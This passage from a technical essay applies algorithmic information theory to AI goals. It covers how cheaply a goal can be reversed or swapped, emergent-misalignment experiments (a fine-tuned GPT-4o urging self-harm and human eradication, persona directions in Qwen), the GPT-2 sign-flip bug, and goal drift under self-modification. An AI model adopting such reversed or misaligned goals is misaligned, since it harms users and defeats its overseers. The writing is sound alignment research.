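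Their measure, MI^q(p:x), is roughly the number of bits by which p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q. Averaged over the coin flips, and up to an additive constant,

E[MI^q(p:x)] ≤ min(|r|, MI^q(r:x)).

On average, then, the process can't produce more information about x than the length of the new code, or more than the new code itself contains about x. (A technical condition is that p must almost always be infinitely long.)

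The argument also helps explain why coin flips are no use. Suppose we give a universal machine access to q and feed it random bits as its program. The easier x is to describe using q, the more likely the machine is to print it. The machine can print x if the random bits begin with r, which has probability 2^(−|r|), and further bits serve as the coin flips that produce p, while others form a program that turns p into x. The probability of printing x this way can't exceed the total probability of printing x. So if the predictors that r produces usually made x much easier to print, x must have been fairly easy to print already. The difference in probability is at most a factor of 2^|r|, or |r| bits.

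Their example of a predictor with an endless string of random bits attached illustrates the same distinction as the notebook. The predictor is infinitely complex but has very little information about the data.

The theorem applies to self-modification if q is the seed, r is the rewriting procedure, p is the rewritten agent and x is the target. An agent can write itself a better rewriting procedure, even a very long one, but this gives it no new information about x, because a short r can produce that procedure by running code already in the seed.

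### Goals that settle only in the limit

The inequalities so far apply to computations that finish. As the Ω agent showed, a goal may also settle without any sign that it has done so. In symbols, Epstein's limit on the gain from a process B of this sort is

I(B(x):y) < I(x:y) + I(⟨x,y⟩;H) + O_B(1),

where H is the halting sequence and O_B(1) is a constant that depends on B. The extra term is K(⟨x,y⟩) − K(⟨x,y⟩|H), the number of bits that access to H would save in describing x and y together.

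This term can be very large. If the target is the first million bits of Ω, the Ω agent eventually settles on exactly that target, and the extra term of about a million bits accounts for the whole gain. A closed system with unlimited memory and time can therefore reach some complicated targets that were not in its seed, as long as they are facts about which programs halt.

Human values don't seem to be facts of that kind, and Levin's *Forbidden Information* gives an argument that they aren't. It proposes an Independence Postulate. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and someone can find a sequence Y in the physical world by following k bits of instructions. Under the postulate, X and Y share fewer than k + n + c bits, where c is a small constant. H has a short mathematical definition, and someone could find the designer's notebook and the computer that holds the seed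 by following short directions, perhaps an address and a desk drawer. If the postulate is true, Epstein's extra term is small for this seed and target, and the collector can't get the notebook's contents by running forever.

The postulate can't be proved. Levin compares it to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, which also can't be proved but has proven arguments in its favour. The main argument for the postulate is that we explain complicated physical processes by reducing them to simpler deterministic and random ones, neither of which can add information about a target. Quantum mechanics works a little differently from ordinary probability, but Levin doubts that any new kind of process would leak information.

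### What reflection can and cannot supply

An agent might try to improve its values by reflection, meaning long reasoning about what it already has in memory. Suppose acting as its designers want depends on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Records in the seed settle 9,000 of them, though many of those answers take a long argument to derive. The records have no bearing on the other 1,000, whose answers are as unpredictable to the agent as coin flips.

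Reflection could be very valuable to this agent. At the start it might act on only a few hundred of the right answers, and after enough reasoning it could have all 9,000. Under the inequalities, those answers count as present in the seed from the beginning, however hard they were to work out. On the remaining 1,000 questions, it will get about 500 right however long it reasons. It may be able to work out which questions these are and avoid acting on them. Ebtekar and colleagues mention proposals for safer agents that rely on the uncertainty even an ideal predictor must have about its environment. Asking the designers would settle the questions, but their replies would be outside input.

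Records of good behaviour can also fit more than one rule for how to behave. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by adapting a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people start to use the system. If "saferous" means safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise, every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data fits both rules equally well. A preference for simple rules would favour "safe", at least in a language that has no short word for "saferous". But the system can't get its first such preference from the data. That preference has to come from the seed or the update rule, so it counts as something the designers supplied.

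The obvious reply is that no one would build such an agent from a blank seed. Today's candidates are language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people praising, blaming, regretting and arguing about what to do, so I(s_0:h) might be very large before the agent begins to reflect. I think this reply is mostly right. There is some evidence on how much a trained model already contains, although it comes from ordinary tasks.

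Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, C(T), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. C(T|θ) is the same when the program can also use a model's weights, θ. The information that the model has about the task is the difference,

C(T) − C(T|θ).

In one study, researchers looked for short programs that adapt three open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to school mathematics, translation and following instructions. The programs contained compressed training examples, small sets of extra weights or compressed prompts. Some that reached strong scores were 151 kilobytes long, and adaptation often took a few kilobytes. Models that had only been through pre-training, the initial training on large collections of text, could need programs of megabytes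 or gigabytes to reach their best scores. Further training reduced the length needed by several orders of magnitude. Shorter programs than those found may exist, so a pre-trained model may already contain more of the needed information than the large figures suggest.

None of the tasks was about values, and the method would be hard to extend to them because it needs a function that scores each answer. For human values, that function would have to be something like h itself. Still, the results make it plausible that a trained model's weights hold most of a long description of what people care about. The weights may lack a much shorter piece of information about which of the many outlooks in human writing the agent should act on.

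Suppose the weights contain full descriptions of a million moral outlooks, and the designers meant one of them. Specifying which one takes only about 20 bits, so the seed already has nearly all the information about the target. Levin's inequality can't rule out the agent gaining those last 20 bits by itself, because the inequality's constants are larger than 20 bits. Shannon's inequality has no such constant, so it still applies. If the seed makes all million outlooks equally likely to be the intended one, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of settling on it, however long it reflects. The same is true of a model that trains only on its own output.

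## Why a few bits are enough to replace a goal

A closed system can reverse its original goal while adding almost no information to it, because the instruction "do the opposite" is very short. A limit on new information therefore does not limit how different the new goal can be from the old one.

### Reversing every preference

Let U be a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score, and let −U give every outcome the negative of that score. A program that receives U for free can print −U by adding a minus sign, so

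K(−U|U) = O(1).

The constant is the length of the program that reverses U, which is the same for every U. Reversing a goal with a billion-bit description therefore takes no more extra bits than reversing one with a hundred-bit description. As with the inverted goal string, the reversal changes goal content by at most a constant, so the bound on the growth of goal content allows a reversal at any step.

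The collector can reverse its goal by inverting its million goal cells. Under the original goal, the highest-scoring list contains exactly the 78,498 primes up to a million. After the inversion, the best list contains the other 921,502 numbers. This list scores −921,502 under the original goal, which is the worst possible score if each number counts only once.

Much smaller changes can take more bits to describe. Suppose the collector changes some of its goal cells, and nothing but a list could say which ones. Constants aside, a typical choice of cells takes this many bits to specify:

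| Cells changed | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | about 11,400 |
| 500,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| 999,000 | about 11,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

The figures come from counting. There are about 2^11,400 ways to choose 1,000 cells out of a million, and just as many ways to choose 1,000 to leave alone. Changing the collector's mind about one arbitrary number takes more bits than changing it about all of them.

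OpenAI reversed a goal by accident in 2019. Its researchers were fine-tuning (further training) GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in ways that human raters liked. The training score combined a reward, learned from the ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's use of language. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the forum post *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards whatever the raters disliked. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the starting passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed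 only when training had finished.

This happened because the learned reward contained detailed information about what the raters disliked, and a model can use that information to produce such text as easily as to avoid it. A random goal would not have had the same effect. As a system's description of what people want becomes more accurate, reversing it specifies more precisely what they don't want.

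### Goals the agent already knows about

Choosing between U and −U takes one bit. If the seed contains a numbered list of N goals, any goal on the list takes only about log N bits to pick out:

K(G_i | s_0) ≤ log N + O(1).

The program that prints the goal contains the goal's number in a list and a routine for looking it up. The number takes 20 bits if the list has a million goals and 30 bits if it has a billion.

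A *library agent* is a collector whose stored knowledge includes a million goal strings, each made from a million coin flips. The library takes up a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. A 20-bit pointer holds the index of the string the agent is using as its goal, and the readout g looks that string up. If the agent overwrites the pointer with another index, its new goal will disagree with the old one about roughly half a million numbers. The new goal has about a million bits of content, all of which were in the library from the start.

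The growth bound counts the whole seed, so if the seed includes a trillion-bit library, the bound allows any million-bit goal. Such a bound is informative only if the agent knows little compared with the length of the goals it might adopt.

A capable agent needs descriptions of goals other than its own, even if its designer never meant to give it spare goals. It can't predict a chess opponent, a burglar or a rival company very well without some idea of what they are trying to do. The same stored bits can serve as a belief about someone else or as the agent's own goal, depending on which part of the program reads them. As an agent learns more about other people's aims, it acquires more goals that it could adopt through a short rewrite. Whether it would choose such a rewrite depends on how it evaluates changes to itself, which is the subject of "Whether an agent keeps its goal and can trust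 its successors".

In a hopeful version of the same argument, if an AI system already understands human values, its designers may need only a short pointer to make those values its goal. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, mentions this argument but is sceptical of it, partly because he doubts that goals and beliefs are separate enough for a goal simply to point at a concept. Even if they are, a short pointer may still be hard to set correctly. Each of the 999,999 wrong goals in the library has a pointer of the same length, and, as with the million moral outlooks, a closed agent can't work out by reflection which goal its designers meant.

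### How little it takes to change a trained model

Some recent experiments on *emergent misalignment* show that a short description can be enough to change a language model's character. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity.

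Many of these experiments use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to some of the matrices, or large tables, that store them. In a rank-1 adapter, the correction to a matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, training sets only 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up about 20 kilobytes.

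Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a single rank-1 adapter on examples of risky financial advice. They attached it to Qwen2.5-14B, whose weights, about 14 billion of them, fill about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each. They then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model score the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply.

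They also found the effect fragile. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. A small adapter can change a model's answers, but some of what looks like a change of character may be a response to superficial features of the data.

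If such a small correction works by selecting something already in the model, that content should be detectable before any fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in the standard instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-14B. The model processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

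To test whether the directions mattered, Nadaf then added them to the internal activity of a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning. This produced misaligned answers, and adding larger amounts produced more, up to 45.4 per cent. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

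This is close to the library agent's pointer. Anyone who has the model can recompute the directions by repeating Nadaf's procedure, so a description of the change needs only the prompts, the procedure and the size of the dose, not the directions' thousands of coordinates. The evidence comes from a single model, though, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so they may encode more than a character.

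In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that the starting model shapes the outcome. The model's internal activity on their test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Other results don't fit a simple switch between stored characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent a range of distinct characters. If so, fine-tuning would erase some stored content as well as select from it. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A one-bit switch from a good character to a bad one wouldn't produce that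 variety, although a longer pointer might. Domingues and colleagues consider it an open question why the misalignment generalises so broadly.

Reversing the change may not restore the original model either. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked a feature of internal activity that it calls a "toxic persona". After a model became misaligned through training on vulnerable code, further training on correct health information weakened the feature but didn't return it to its original level.

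Researchers have measured description lengths more directly for skills. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a 4,358-bit program that raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model on school mathematics problems to 72.2 per cent. Without such a program, none of the models they tested scored above 29.6 per cent. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) recovered 73 to 90 per cent of full retraining's performance on reasoning tests with a rank-1 adapter on another 32-billion-parameter model.

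In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further by training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. This raised the score of a model with about 7 billion weights from 76 to 91 per cent on the same kind of school problems. The full description of the change is somewhat longer than 26 bytes, because it includes the code that spreads the 13 numbers across the model's weights.

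Finding those 26 bytes took far more information than they contain. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each, so training used 90,000 right-or-wrong verdicts to set 208 bits. When they trained the model on worked answers instead, it reached only 83 per cent with the same 13 numbers.

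Outside training made all of these changes to characters and skills, so the experiments don't show that a closed system would make similar changes to itself. They measure only how briefly a change can be described to someone who already has the model.

### Why behaviour does not settle what the goal is

So far, "the goal" has meant the output of the readout g. Suppose the collector leaves its goal cells alone but rewrites one instruction, so that it adds a number to its list when the corresponding cell contains 0 instead of 1. It will behave exactly as if it had inverted every cell. But g only copies out the cells, so by that definition the goal has not changed.

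Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which says what is good, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. For any planner p, they define an anti-planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite:

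−p(R) = p(−R).

Giving the anti-planner the reversed reward cancels the two minus signs, so −p(−R) = p(R). An agent that competently pursues R therefore behaves the same in every situation as an agent that works against −R, and no one can tell them apart by observing their behavior.

A short program turns either pair into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a small constant in any reasonable programming language. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, therefore gives no significant reason to favor the other explanation over the perverse one.

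Simplicity can even favour explanations that nobody would accept. In one, the planner ignores its reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, and the reward is zero for everything. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both are within a constant of the lowest possible complexity, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these two contain almost nothing else.

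They argue, less formally, that the explanation people would consider correct is longer. For a human, it would have to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. People's judgements about this vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so behaviour alone doesn't contain all this information. Measures of simplicity that also count running time don't solve the problem.

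The result directly affects goal content, as in the case of the collector whose goal string came from a million coin flips. If the string is its goal, the goal content is about a million bits. If the string is instead part of a planner that ignores its reward, and the reward is zero for every number, the goal content is tiny. Both descriptions predict the same list of numbers, so the collector's behaviour doesn't determine how many bits its goal contains.

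Looking inside the program can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling, which means matching his bet. She might want to win his money, or she might want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below a half, she seems to want to lose. But this reading assumes that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, which the label alone doesn't establish.

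Someone therefore has to supply assumptions that the observations don't contain, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". For a self-modifying program, the choice of g plays this role.

### How concepts change the length of a goal

Even when everyone agrees on what an agent's goal is, the length of its description depends on the concepts available for stating it. Ngo gives the example of a person who believed the Earth was flat and wanted to reach its edge. The goal is simple in that person's picture of the world, but awkward to state for someone who knows the Earth is round, because the description has to include an imaginary world in which the Earth has an edge.

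Conditional complexity gives a way to express this. If the string O contains all of an agent's concepts, K(G|O) is the length of the goal when the concepts come free. It is related to the ordinary goal content by

K(G) ≤ K(O) + K(G|O) + O(1).

Suppose the collector has a stored routine that lists the primes. Given that routine, the collector's original goal takes only a few bits to state. If the collector deletes the routine, K(G|O) rises to perhaps a few hundred bits, although the goal string, and therefore K(G), hasn't changed. An agent can therefore make its goal look simpler or more complicated by reorganising its knowledge, without changing any preference.

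Ngo thinks that such reorganisation will often change the goal too. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it finds simpler and more general concepts, and goals that fit them badly become inconvenient to keep. The person who wanted to reach the edge of the Earth might decide to go to space or one of the poles instead. One reply is that better concepts only shorten the goal's description. An agent that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the first ten numbers may discover that it can call them "the even numbers", but it will still pick from the same five.

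Both can happen, and a shorter description doesn't show which one did. The test is whether the agent now ranks any outcomes differently. In the even numbers example, it clearly doesn't. In the edge of the Earth example, none of the outcomes that the old goal ranked highest are possible, so there may be no single correct translation.

New concepts don't let a goal exceed the growth bound, because K(G) includes the information needed to describe them. In a closed system, the concepts also come from the seed and the update rule.

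### Choosing the readout in advance

The choice of readout leaves an opening for cheating. Like the readout with a built-in table of random bits, a readout can simply contain a copy of any goal h. A designer could then announce that the collector had held the values in the notebook all along. But anyone who has both the state s and this readout g can compute h, so

K(h|s) ≤ K(g) + O(1).

The readout must therefore contribute at least as many bits as the state lacks. A readout that extracts a complicated goal from an unrelated state has to be long, although a short one can turn a stored goal into its opposite.

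The readouts that researchers use for language models are very long. Domingues and colleagues have two other models score each answer. One of these judges, Llama-3.1-70B, has about 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, or more than a trillion bits. Since the growth bound includes K(g), it could allow a huge amount of goal content that came from the judge. They also report earlier findings that the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially without any change to the model, when a different judge scores the same answers or researchers move the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned.

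The best reply to these objections is to choose the readout and the programming language before looking at the system, and then to keep them fixed. If g comes free, the bound becomes

K(G_t | g) ≤ K(s_0) + K(F) + K(t) + O(1).

The size of the judge no longer matters, because the inequality includes only the content that doesn't come from the judge. Since the same g applies at every step, a difference between two readings must come from a difference in the system's state.

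Vergara-Browne and colleagues fix their language by measuring program lengths on a Python interpreter and treating all Python libraries as part of the machine, so a program can call them without becoming much longer. To exclude contrived languages, Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing both a planner and its reward, add no more than c bits. They let the reader decide how small c should be, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

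Fixing these choices in advance makes the bounds true for the chosen readout, but it doesn't show that the readout identifies what the agent is actually pursuing. The limit on growth is less sensitive to this problem because it holds for every short readout. Under any readout of up to 1,000 bits, the collector's goal content can exceed the complexity of its seed, update rule and step number by at most 1,000 bits plus a constant.

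Whether the goal has reversed can depend entirely on the readout. The collector described earlier rewrote one instruction and began adding the numbers marked 0. One short readout copies the goal cells. Another also checks that instruction, and inverts the string if the program adds numbers marked 0. Before the rewrite, both give the primes as the collector's goal. Afterwards, the first still gives the primes, but the second gives every number except the primes.

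## How goals are lost or drift, and what preserves them

A closed system needs an enormously long time to build up a complicated goal, but it can destroy one almost at once. The growth bound limits how large K(G_t) can get, but no general bound keeps it from falling. Suppose the collector's goal string came from a million coin flips. A loop of a few instructions can write a 0 into every goal cell, which reduces the goal content from about a million bits to a few dozen plus a constant.

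Gain and loss differ because a deterministic update can merge many states into one but can't split one into many. All 2^1,000,000 possible goal strings lead to the same string of zeros, and afterwards nothing in the goal cells shows which one was there. If the rest of memory has no copy, the loss is permanent for as long as the system stays closed. The number of bits missing from the state is K(G_0|s_t). A program that prints the original goal from s_t could always run the system forward for n more steps and work from the later state instead. With F fixed, this short derivation gives

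K(G_0 | s_t) ≤ K(G_0 | s_{t+n}) + K(n) + O(1).

If an agent's state lacks a million bits of the original goal, it will therefore still lack nearly a million after any physically possible run, however thoroughly the agent searches its memory.

Simple goals are easier to regain. If the collector erased the primes, a few lines of code could produce them again, but without some record that the primes had been its goal, it would have no reason to prefer them to the squares. The library agent has a similar problem when it overwrites its 20-bit pointer. It still has all million goal strings, but it can't work out which one it used to follow. (Language models trained on their own output also lose content, through sampling.)

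### When the update rule is reversible

Some update rules never merge two states. A rule is reversible if every state has exactly one predecessor, so that anyone who has the rule and the current state can run the system backwards. The replay argument behind the growth bound then works in both directions:

|K(s_t) − K(s_0)| ≤ K(F) + K(t) + O(1).

Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, prove a more exact version for any computable one-to-one map f. Up to a constant, the change in a state's complexity equals the change in the information it shares with f, which can't exceed K(f), the complexity of f. If the initial state shares no information with f, its complexity can't fall by more than the constant. They put K(t), the complexity of a duration t, below 219 bits for any duration up to the age of the universe, even when t is counted in steps of the Planck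 time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds.

The goal can still disappear, because g may depend on only part of the state. Suppose a reversible machine has a four-bit goal register containing 1011 and a four-bit workspace containing zeros. It first flips each workspace bit whose matching goal bit is 1, then flips each goal bit whose matching workspace bit is 1.

| | Goal register | Workspace |
|---|---|---|
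| Start | 1011 | 0000 |
| After the first operation | 1011 | 1011 |
| After the second operation | 0000 | 1011 |

Repeating either operation undoes it, so the machine has lost no information. But the readout now returns 0000. With million-bit registers, the same two operations would reduce the goal content from a million bits to almost nothing, while the content of the whole state would hardly change.

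The old goal may also be harder to find than in this example. If the workspace had started with 0110, the registers would have ended with 0110 and 1101. These differ exactly where the old goal had a 1, but neither is the old goal itself. If the workspace's initial contents were random, neither register alone would carry any information about it. Further reversible steps could scatter the old goal's bits across the whole memory. A designer who knew the complete state and the step number could recover the goal by running the machine backwards, but the agent would meanwhile act on whatever its goal register contained.

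Ordinary computers are not reversible, because writing a 0 over a cell destroys the cell's old value. But researchers showed in the 1970s and 1980s that a reversible machine can efficiently simulate any computation if it keeps the extra information needed to retrace its steps (recounted in Taati 2021, *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*). An agent on such a machine would keep a complete record of its former goals.

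### What erasure costs

In classical physics, the exact motion of every particle is reversible, so erasing a memory cell moves its information into the surroundings as heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so erasing a million-bit goal could release as little as 3 × 10^−15 joules.

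According to *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018), Landauer was correcting von Neumann's belief that every operation on a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Only operations that lose information must do so, such as AND, whose output doesn't always reveal its inputs. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) states the principle in a form that also covers the merging of two computation paths. Paths merge in this way when two agents with different goals, but otherwise identical memories, both overwrite their goals with zeros.

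The minimum heat released by erasing a string depends on the string's description length rather than on the number of cells it fills. Ebtekar and Hutter show that when a simple deterministic rule takes a state x to a state y, the heat released is at least K(x|y) times k_B T ln 2, up to a constant number of bits. Erasing a million coin flips therefore releases at least a million bits' worth of heat. Erasing the string for the primes could release a few hundred bits' worth at most, because the machine can compute a second copy from a short program, use it to cancel the original, and then run the computation backwards to remove the copy.

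### Noise and majority votes

A stray particle that flips a goal cell counts as outside input. But if such flips are independent of the target and of the machine's state, they carry no more information about the target than internal coin flips do. Such noise can only reduce the Shannon information that the goal has about h.

However, noise can increase goal content. Suppose it flips each goal cell with a probability of 1 per cent, so about 10,000 of the million cells change. A collector that started with the primes now has a goal of about 81,000 bits, because describing the string now requires specifying which cells flipped. If the goal string instead started as a perfect copy of the designer's notebook, its content stays at about a million bits, but the information it shares with the notebook falls to about 919,000 bits. After 100 rounds, 43 per cent of the cells are wrong and the shared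 information is about 13,000 bits.

Extra copies slow the damage. The collector could store its goal string three times and, after each round of noise, set every cell to the value that most of the copies have. A cell then ends up wrong only if noise has flipped at least two of its three copies, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The same calculation for larger numbers of copies gives these results for one round:

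| Copies | Chance that a cell is wrong | Average number wrong in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 298 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

The votes have to be regular. With three copies and a vote after every round, about 3 per cent of the cells are wrong after 100 rounds. If the collector votes only once, at the end, about 40 per cent are wrong, because each copy is nearly random by then.

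A vote can restore a goal only because the copies still contain it. If the designers made a mistake when they copied the notebook into the seed, the collector would preserve the mistake as reliably as the rest.

### Why a sealed machine cannot correct errors forever

Many different damaged states lead to the same repaired state, so error correction is a form of erasure. In the three-copy example, each round of noise adds about 81,000 bits of entropy to each copy, and the vote has to remove a total of roughly 240,000 bits. The minimum heat released by this erasure is less than 10^−15 joules. But a machine that can't release any heat gradually warms up, and thermal noise makes errors more frequent. The machine could avoid erasing anything by keeping a log of every correction, but the log would fill a spare gigabyte after about 33,000 rounds, even if noise never corrupted it.

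Reversible hardware can avoid the heat produced by erasing information, but it can't remove noise. Taati analyses a reversible computer in which noise affects every cell at every step. The proof tracks the gap between the memory's entropy and its maximum possible entropy, which is one bit per cell. Reversible operations leave the entropy unchanged, while noise pushes it towards the maximum. If noise flips each cell with a probability of 1 per cent, the gap shrinks by at least 2 per cent at every step. For a million cells, it falls below one bit within 684 steps, and the memory then holds less than one bit of information about its initial state. Doubling the memory adds only about 34 steps. No error-correcting program can prevent this, because on such a machine the program would also consist of reversible operations.

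A machine can last longer if it starts with many copies of its input. One construction begins a computation of d steps with 3^d copies of every input bit. After each step, it takes a majority vote within each group of three copies, leaving a third as many. Twenty steps would need about 3.5 billion copies of each bit. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues prove in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* that such exponential growth is unavoidable for reversible circuits that receive all their inputs at the start. They extend the result to quantum circuits, where error correction needs a supply of fresh bits in a known state throughout the computation.

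*Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* describes reversible circuits that correct errors, and calculates an upper limit on the entropy they must release. Taati leaves open whether a reversible machine could do better if it worked on a small part of its memory at a time, so that the rest was mostly unaffected by noise.

A system that receives no outside information can still exchange energy with its surroundings. A computer that draws power and gives off heat gains no information about the designer's notebook by doing so, and it can keep correcting errors for as long as the power lasts. Even then, independent errors will eventually hit most of the copies of some cell between two votes. Adding copies makes the expected time before this happens exponentially longer, but it never removes the risk.

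### Preserving values for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that methods like these could preserve detailed values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and define it as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

Their argument is strongest on storage. The chance that random local damage changes the majority vote falls exponentially with the number of copies, so a computation of w operations needs only about log w times as much hardware to keep its overall error rate constant. For storage, error-correcting codes need less space than whole copies. With errors in 1 per cent of cells, Shannon's theory implies that about 9 per cent extra space is enough in principle for a very long string, whereas a three-way vote needs 200 per cent extra.

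These calculations assume digital data and independent errors. A meteor that destroys a computer also destroys every copy inside it, so Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping copies in many places on Earth, and eventually in space, and replacing any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

Some values are too subtle to write down as rules. For these, an institution could store a whole mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. The institution could then start a fresh copy whenever it needed a judgement about a new situation.

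Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't stop a correctly running program from changing its own values. An AI system that has to act in the world must keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new knowledge could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a well-tested state and having versions that have learned less supervise versions that have learned more. They also suggest asking many copies with slightly different experiences and taking a majority vote. Like a vote over memory cells, this vote removes random errors but not errors that most of the copies share.

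It may also be unclear whether a change is drift or a sensible response to new facts. Two suggested warning signs are that a less-informed copy of the system rejects a fair summary of the new view, and that copies reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. If an argument kept producing these signs, the institution could stop its systems from considering it. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology, which would preserve the values even if reflection would have led to their rejection.

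Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, but don't predict that anyone will build one. Their case assumes that people learn to align AGI, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the values than that the information would survive. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. Stability can last only until usable energy runs out, for the same reason that a sealed machine can't correct errors forever.

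### Errors that an agent chooses for itself

An agent on perfect hardware can still drift if it makes slightly poor choices about its own future. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* calculates how bad this drift can get. It uses the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which each action also picks the next policy. The agent earns between 0 and 1 points at each step and discounts the future, so a point one step later is worth γ times as much, where γ is below 1. The most it can expect from any step onwards is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points if γ is 0.9.

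The model distinguishes four imperfections:

- **Imperfect optimisation.** The agent's choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted points.
- **A wrong utility function.** The agent's scores for what happens differ from the correct ones by up to ε.
- **Wrong beliefs.** The probabilities it gives to its next observation are off by up to ε.
- **Impatience.** It discounts the future more steeply than it should.

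Only imperfect optimisation gets worse with time. By step t, the agent's current policy can be expected to earn less than its original policy would if someone put it back in charge. The greatest possible difference is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

At the start, the agent discounts a loss of δ points at step t to γ^(t−1)δ. If it tolerates errors of up to ε at the start, it can therefore accept any later loss for which γ^(t−1)δ is no more than ε, and the later the loss comes, the larger it can be.

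With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.1 points at step 23, 1 point at step 45, and all 10 points by step 67. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes about 920 steps to reach the worst case.

A simple example comes close to this limit. Each policy in a numbered series does the right thing and hands over to the next, until the number passes a deadline, after which every policy does the wrong thing forever. When the agent starts, the wrong actions are so far off that the discounted loss is less than 0.01, so the plan counts as nearly perfect. The environment returns the same observation at every step, so the agent needs no outside input to go wrong. The policies differ only in their numbers, which take very few bits to describe, so the growth bound doesn't stop the decline either.

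The loss from imperfect knowledge doesn't build up in this way. An agent that has a slightly wrong utility function but always makes the best choice according to it will never pick a successor that does worse by that function, so it pursues the same, nearly correct goal at every step. With the numbers above, the loss is at most 0.2 points out of 10 from the wrong utility function and at most 1.65 from wrong beliefs, at both step 1 and step 1,000. For the same reason, the agent never corrects its utility function.

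These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't predict that real agents will reach them. It assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor penalizes self-modification itself, and that no human steps in to correct it. The result matters only to someone who discounts the distant future less than the agent does. If the agent's discounting reflects what people want, the total loss is never more than ε. If designers added it only to make planning easier, they could end up with an agent that works well for a while and then fails completely.

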